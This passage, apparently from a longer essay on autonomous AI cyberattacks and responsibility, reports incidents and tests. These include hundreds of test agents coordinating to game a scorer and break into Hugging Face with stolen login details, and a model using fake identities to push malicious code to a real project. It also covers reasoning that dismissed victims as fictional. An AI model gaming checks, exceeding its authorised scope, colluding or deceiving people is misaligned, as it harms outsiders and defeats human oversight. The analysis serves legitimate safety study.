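The bottom row is almost the same as the Morris worm's row in the earlier table. By 1988, a graduate student had reduced the human part of an attack to making a decision and setting a rule. The kind of attack this applies to has changed since 2025. Until then, someone who wanted to break into a particular government's systems, look around, and take the personnel files had to do it themselves or hire people who could.

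### Rival claims to be first

Between November 2025 and November 2026, companies and journalists announced the first autonomous AI attack at least three times. The word "autonomous" has a different meaning in each announcement, so the announcements contradict one another less than their headlines suggest.

| Claim made by | First what | What people still did | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
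| Anthropic, November 2025 | Attack carried out largely without human intervention, at scale | Chose targets, approved each break-in, checked results | Claude, which it also recommends for defence |
| Dream, August 2026 | Autonomous attack on a government | Chose the main targets, built the system, deceived the model | AI and security for governments |
| Google, November 2026 | Attack automated from finding the flaw to using it | Built the system, supplied accounts, launched it | Security software and investigations |

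Anthropic claimed that the model did most of the work but had to stop for approval. Dream claimed that a sequence of work ran for days without approvals, and it called the attack "near-autonomous". Some headlines dropped "near". Tom's Hardware called it the first "end-to-end autonomous" cyberattack, and SecureWorld went further with *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that the attack happened, but that doesn't confirm how little of the work people did.

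The claim that Taiwan was the first government attacked in this way also depends on how autonomous an attack must be to count. Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that Claude had got into government agencies. Tenable quotes Trey Ford as saying that the Taiwan attack was only "the first one we’ve heard about".

On 8 September, four weeks after Dream's announcement, Google said it had seen no fully autonomous attack in the wild, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026). Google wasn't necessarily rejecting Dream's account, because the statement appeared in a review of the second quarter and the Taiwan attack took place in July. Google's claim in November was about exploit_agent, which Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, described to Information Age as the first case her team had identified in which hackers used language models to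 automate finding the flaw, writing the attack and breaking in. The agents in Taiwan mostly didn't work this way. They got in through weak passwords and ordinary mistakes in how people had set up the systems.

All three companies benefit when customers worry about AI attacks. Google promoted its own product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) on the same day it published the exploit_agent findings. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* describes Dream as a "sovereign AI firm", meaning that it supplies AI to governments, the customers most likely to worry about Taiwan. Anthropic's position is more awkward because its announcement was also an admission that spies had used its product.

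The companies' commercial interest is a reason to rely more on the details in their reports than on the label. Some of those details make the attacks look less impressive, such as Claude's invented results, Dream's remarks on the work behind the system, and the file that prompts the user for API keys. A commercial interest isn't evidence that a report is false, though, and these companies are often the only ones with the data.

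### What hackers still do

Forlini writes that hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters", a comparison that fits some of the cases better than others. A babysitter stays nearby and steps in if something goes wrong. The operators of the 2025 campaign had more to do than that, because Claude needed their permission at every important step. Forlini writes that the hacker with 1,200 targets had nothing further to do after launching the agents, which is less than a babysitter does.

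Hackers have good reasons to watch their AI agents. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker whose agent had started a file server in its own home directory. This put the hacker's tools, target lists and records on the open internet, where Unit 42's researchers found them. Nobody had told the agent to start the server, and a person watching it might have noticed. The agent also searched for weak systems by itself, but according to Tenable, the hacker made the confirmed break-ins by hand.

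People also have to get the models to cooperate. In Taiwan, as in the 2025 campaign, the attackers presented the work as an authorised security test. (Tenable says in one place that the agents rephrased the job this way themselves, but Surace and CyberScoop attribute it to the attackers.) Unlike a gun or a worm, a model may refuse an attacker's instructions, and the comparison with a gun leaves this out. Such refusals don't show that the model has a conscience, since training can make them likely without one.

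Anthropic ended the 2025 campaign's use of Claude by banning the accounts, and the hackers could only open new ones or go elsewhere. A company that runs the model can therefore stop an attack even after the operator has stopped paying attention. This check is getting weaker because hackers can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to run, and use them on computers they control. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspected one group of running such models inside its victims' cloud computers. In that arrangement, the victim pays to run the model and no AI company sees the requests.

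### A test with the people removed

Real attacks are poor evidence of how far a model could get alone, because investigators have to infer what people did from the traces the hackers left. The UK government's AI Security Institute avoids this problem by building simulated company networks and letting models attack them. The testers choose the target and start the run, but don't help after that.

The institute's best-known network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over. According to The Decoder, the institute estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. In later results reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls, in three of ten.

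The Last Ones was a small and weakly defended network, so the AI Security Institute built harder ones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the latest. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security, and its designers left no deliberate way in, so a model has to find one they didn't know about.

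EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) lists the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 11 runs, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs |

Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* ("Twelve attempts, twelve successes. GPT-6.2 passed AISI's hardest cyber range"), adds that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

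The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be much below 78%, though it may be less than 100%. At 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be 0.78¹², or about 5%. The estimate applies only to this network, and others may be harder or easier to enter. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public version would probably refuse a customer who asked it to do the same.

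Even so, this test is the clearest evidence available that a person doesn't have to approve the stages of a break-in. In 2025 Anthropic could reasonably describe the model's errors, such as made-up login details, as an obstacle to full autonomy. A model that made the same errors with nobody checking its work would be unlikely to get through Zero Energy twelve times in a row. The test doesn't cover the decision to attack, which the testers made.

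### Getting past obstacles

The Morris worm could use only the methods that its author had written, but a language-model agent can read an error message and write something new in response. Tenable describes an attack by hackers whom researchers call JADEPUFFER, in which an agent tried to add login details to a system and failed. Within 31 seconds, it worked out that a piece of software was missing, wrote a correction and tried again.

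An agent can also look things up, as a human hacker might and a worm cannot. The system used against Taiwan had sessions called "Learning Cycles", in which agents searched public databases and research for methods that suited their target systems. Once, they followed a link in a government website to the manual for the national login system, downloaded sample code and examined it for flaws. Dream calls this a fully autonomous decision, but nothing the agents found in the code led to a confirmed break-in.

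exploit_agent differs most from the Morris worm when defenders respond. Patches were enough to defeat the worm, but exploit_agent uses each new patch as the starting point for its next attack. Defenders can still win by installing patches quickly, but they have to keep doing it because no single patch stops the system.

These systems can adapt, but Otto reports that Google found they trade stealth for speed and leave a good deal of evidence behind. Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of two software fixes in October 2026, but most didn't work. TrendAI's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, think AI has given attackers a bigger workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Zero Energy is some evidence that this description is incomplete, since nobody had deliberately left a weakness to find. But most victims in 2026 had weak passwords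 or old software, and an attacker who can try a thousand targets for $4 each doesn't need to be good at defeating stronger defences.

### Whether such a system is narrow

exploit_agent only turns software patches into attacks, so it is narrow AI by the definition used so far. It may therefore seem to prove that narrow AI can carry out a skilled break-in without an operator.

The difficulty is that the system's parts are general. It sends queries to large language models that can also translate a letter or explain a tax form. Some of these models run on the hackers' own computers, and others belong to AI companies. The hackers used this generality, because to attack a program it has never seen, a system has to read the code, guess what the programmers were worried about and write new code. A Harpy drone, by contrast, only has to match a radar signal with a list.

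One way to decide is by how much work it would take to give the system a different job. The exploit_agent system is narrow only because of the instructions its builders gave it, so someone could replace them and have the same models sorting invoices that day. The Harpy drone is narrow because of how it works, and engineers would have to design a new system to do the same task.

This makes no difference to somebody whose website the system attacks, but it matters for Yampolskiy's argument, which relied on the assumption that a narrow system has no model of the world outside its task. The models in exploit_agent have information about banks, police forces and other people's computers, whatever job they are doing. So exploit_agent isn't an example of the narrow AI that he considers a mere tool, even if its builders only ever use it as one.

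A general model can also fail by doing something other than its assigned task. A Harpy that malfunctions may hit the wrong radar or fall into the sea. The agent that Unit 42 studied was supposed to look for weak systems but published its owner's files instead. Instructions restrict a general model to one task only as long as the model follows them.

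## Attacks that no person ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. Later that month, an agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. In both cases, people had started the agents and told them to hack, but only into practice targets. Someone had decided on the attacks by worms, drones and hackers' agents before they began, but it is much harder to find a person who decided on these two.

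### How a test led to Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to break into the computer running it. As proof, the agent brings back a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data. Under the instructions, an agent could use only the flaw named in its exercise and would fail if it got in any other way.

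Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), explains that many of the exercises were impossible, though the makers of ExploitGym hadn't intended this. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the named flaw doesn't provide a way in.

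Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95% of those that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its anti-hacking filters for the test. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Statements about what they believed or wanted are based on that text and on what they did next.

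They got from the exercise to Hugging Face in six steps:

1. Pass the test. OpenAI gave the agents this goal.
2. Find another way to pass. Agents that couldn't get in through the named flaw began looking for ways to cheat.
3. Get help. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, one agent realised that it could leave messages there, and asked the others for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
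4. Find out how the scoring worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without using the named flaws. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the flags. They wanted to know more about the scorer so that they could fool it.
5. Look for clues at Hugging Face. The agent that had started the message board found a dataset there of another AI model's attempts at a similar test. The owner had to approve each reader, so the agent asked whether anyone had login details.
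6. Break in. On 10 July, a second agent found working login details that somebody had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there.

If passing the test is all that matters, each step is a fairly sensible response to the one before. Hugging Face isn't involved until the fifth step, and nobody who had read only OpenAI's instructions could have guessed that it would be.

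The break-in was also pointless. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never built the check the agents were guarding against, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night. They got into several private database records and code repositories but found little that helped them with the scorer. Many of the agents, including the leading ones, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

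### Why hundreds of agents joined

A few agents found the way in, and hundreds followed. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and used AI systems to classify their reasons for joining. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
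| Getting login details or computers that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. Many had no clear idea how the break-in would help with either, but hoped to come across something interesting and share it.

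Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it. About 700 took part in total, including agents active at other times. Their decisions were not independent, because the agents were copies of one or two models and read the same messages, and a quarter of the sample had an assignment from another agent or had taken a share of the work.

Wijk and colleagues found no agent that mistook hacking Hugging Face for part of the exercise. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the practice server. Another observed that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

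A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another had a login that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but chose not to do so because of the ethical risk, though it went on investigating with stolen login details. A third asked the message board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the email was never sent. So these agents could recognise a limit and keep to it during a break-in. This part of the analysis covered only 10 to 30 agents, and others may also have refused.

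None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the records found that between three and six agents had considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed login details wasn't its task, and others thought they had nobody to tell.

### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and agreed seven questions with them, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it took out some details of how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators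 in future and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

The amount of material was a bigger problem. There were about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Three people couldn't read them in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made errors that they took some time to notice, and it had also taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied about what it read, but they can't rule that out. They couldn't question the research model.

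The basic facts are better supported than the motives, because the messages still exist and Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of them back to the agents that wrote them. An AI system compiled the table of reasons from its reading of what other AI systems wrote, and nobody checked the table in detail.

### The attack on a software project

The second case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the Zero Energy network. In late July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it normally did in such tests.

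AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions of this kind in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 picked a public project on GitHub, a code-sharing website, researched its maintainers and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm, but in several cases only someone's vigilance had prevented harm.

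AISI thinks the model did all this to solve the exercise. As at OpenAI, mistakes in the set-up had made the task look impossible in some runs without breaking the rules. But Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the mistakes don't explain all the attacks. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI hadn't told it not to because it assumed that a model with modern safety training wouldn't need the instruction.

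Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". However, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. If it really believed the maintainer was fictional, it made a terrible mistake but didn't decide to attack a real person.

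### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested this explanation by rerunning the attack in a simulation. On a long job, Mythos 5 works from a summary of what it has done so far. AISI took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. It then let the model continue while another program imitated the internet's responses. In separate runs, AISI asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

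With about four pieces of evidence in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay, which suggests that lack of information was not the only cause. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The order might work better in the agent's main instructions, where people would normally put it.

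The model's arguments were suspicious too. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, though many human programmers who use Claude keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly bad argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they have only indirect evidence for that.

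So the soldier's excuse probably doesn't apply to Mythos 5. It seems to have formed its belief about the maintainer partly because the belief allowed it to carry on. This is somewhat uncertain because the evidence is largely the model's own statements, and the replays were themselves simulations.

### How other models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

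| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
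| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never tried to deliver the code. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wasn't able to, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might well have tried.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 behaved much better, while OpenAI's models got worse. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

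Both trends are hard to interpret because models increasingly notice that they are being tested. Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fake. It may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet, so its 32% could be too high. The newer Claude models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have behaved better because of this suspicion, so their scores could be too low. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to training.

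All these results come from hacking exercises. A model that has spent hours trying to break into one computer may be more likely to break into another than a model that is sorting invoices. Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to other kinds of work.

### The case that people pulled the trigger

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. On this view, OpenAI is responsible even though it never named Hugging Face as a target, because anyone who launches thousands of skilled AI hackers behind weak barriers can expect a break-in somewhere.

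Events before the attack support this. By 26 June, agents in earlier runs had taken control of the same software store and were using it to message one another. On 4 July, their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its tests, dealt with the weakness that had given the agents control, and moved to a fresh copy of the store. It allowed the experiments to restart on 7 July, and within a day the new agents were exchanging messages through the store. Whatever OpenAI knew about the earlier messages, it knew that its agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to download from.

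Outside experts were just as critical of the precautions. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had an internet connection by accident, and AISI provided one on purpose. In every case, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents: "You just don’t test without monitoring." The programmer Simon Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" once AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. AISI says that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

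This is a strong case for holding OpenAI responsible. It also makes the break-in a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap, which concerns people who took proper care. But an attack can be foreseeable even if nobody ordered it. Suppose a delivery company gives its drivers schedules that they can't keep without speeding, and one of them crashes into a shop. The company could have foreseen the crash and may deserve most of the blame, but the driver still chose to speed down that street.

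### The case that nobody chose the attack

OpenAI's instructions allowed an attack using one flaw in one practice program and excluded everything else, so no rule of OpenAI's covered Hugging Face. Defenders of the tool view usually reply that a person chose the victim earlier by setting a rule, but that does not apply here. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen Hugging Face on a list of proposed targets would surely have removed it.

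During the break-in, the agents worked very well for three days, finding login details, sharing out the work and getting past one barrier after another. At least some of them also considered whether to go ahead, noted a reason against it, and continued, which people would call a decision if a person had done it. A defender could also call the break-in a malfunction, but it differs on both counts from one like a brake failure, in which the brake stops working and nobody decides anything.

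The six tasks divide like this:

| Case | Deciding to attack | Target | Moment | Steps | Obstacles | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, on OpenAI's computers |
| Software project on GitHub | Machine, perhaps believing the victim was part of the test | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, until a person refused the code | Machine, until AISI stopped it |

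The table leaves out much of what people did. They built and trained the models, told them to hack something, and paid for the computers. The attack depended on all of this, but none of it was part of the attack, just as teaching an employee to drive isn't part of a robbery in which he later drives the getaway car.

### A given goal and a chosen step

The decision to attack was the agents' own, even if their only goal was the one OpenAI had given them, to pass its test. In the same way, a spy whose government has ordered him to get a set of plans may decide alone to drug the guard, and that step is his choice even though the government set the goal.

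Most human attacks are also a means to some other goal. A burglar breaks a window to get at the jewellery, and would rather find the door open. A person who shoots for money has decided to attack just as much as one who shoots out of hatred. By the same standard, a machine can decide to attack Hugging Face to get a test score, even if someone else told it to get that score. Someone who thinks that only living things have norms, because only they have to keep themselves alive, can deny that the agents cared about the score, but the intrusion into Hugging Face would have been the same either way.

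Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also makes the origin of the goal irrelevant, but in a different way. Ferreira calls an agent delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning that it is authorised to act on that person's behalf and the person can revoke the authorisation. Without a mandate the agent is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside. Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership. While a mandate is in force, responsibility lies with the principal, the person the agent acts for. Otherwise it lies with the owner, who keeps the agent running and can switch it off.

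By this definition, OpenAI's agents were delegated, not autonomous, because OpenAI had set their task and could withdraw it. The attack was outside their mandate, but OpenAI was both their principal and their owner, and either role makes it answerable for what they did. California can therefore hold OpenAI responsible without pretending that it chose the victim.

The definition works less well as a guide to who was in control. OpenAI kept the authority to stop its agents throughout the attack, but that authority was of little use without knowing what was happening. The definition also makes autonomy depend on facts outside the machine. If a hacker launched an agent and then died, nobody would hold a mandate over it, and the agent would become autonomous without any change in what it was doing. This is a reasonable way to decide who is answerable for an attack. But in deciding whether an attack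 needs an operator, the fact that nobody was directing OpenAI's agents matters more than the fact that somebody could have.

Ferreira also writes that a system can lose its agency when it drifts outside what it was authorised to do. This seems wrong as a description of the break-in. A bank clerk who embezzles has gone beyond the job, but few people would say that this makes the clerk less of an agent.

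The agents' treatment of one another is the best evidence that they had an aim OpenAI hadn't given them. They were told to pass their own exercises, but some gave up their chance of passing to help the others. They volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs and whose results only other agents would see. One still had much of its computing budget left when others urged it to go ahead. It hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another noticed that nothing in its task told it to help other agents, but thought that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair.

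There are less dramatic explanations. Many of these agents believed they had already failed, so they were giving up very little. An OpenAI researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, and they may have carried the habit over to a message board where nobody wanted it. That would fit Aguirre's description of a goal only indirectly connected with a system's training, since OpenAI would have taught the agents to cooperate and they would have found this use for it themselves.
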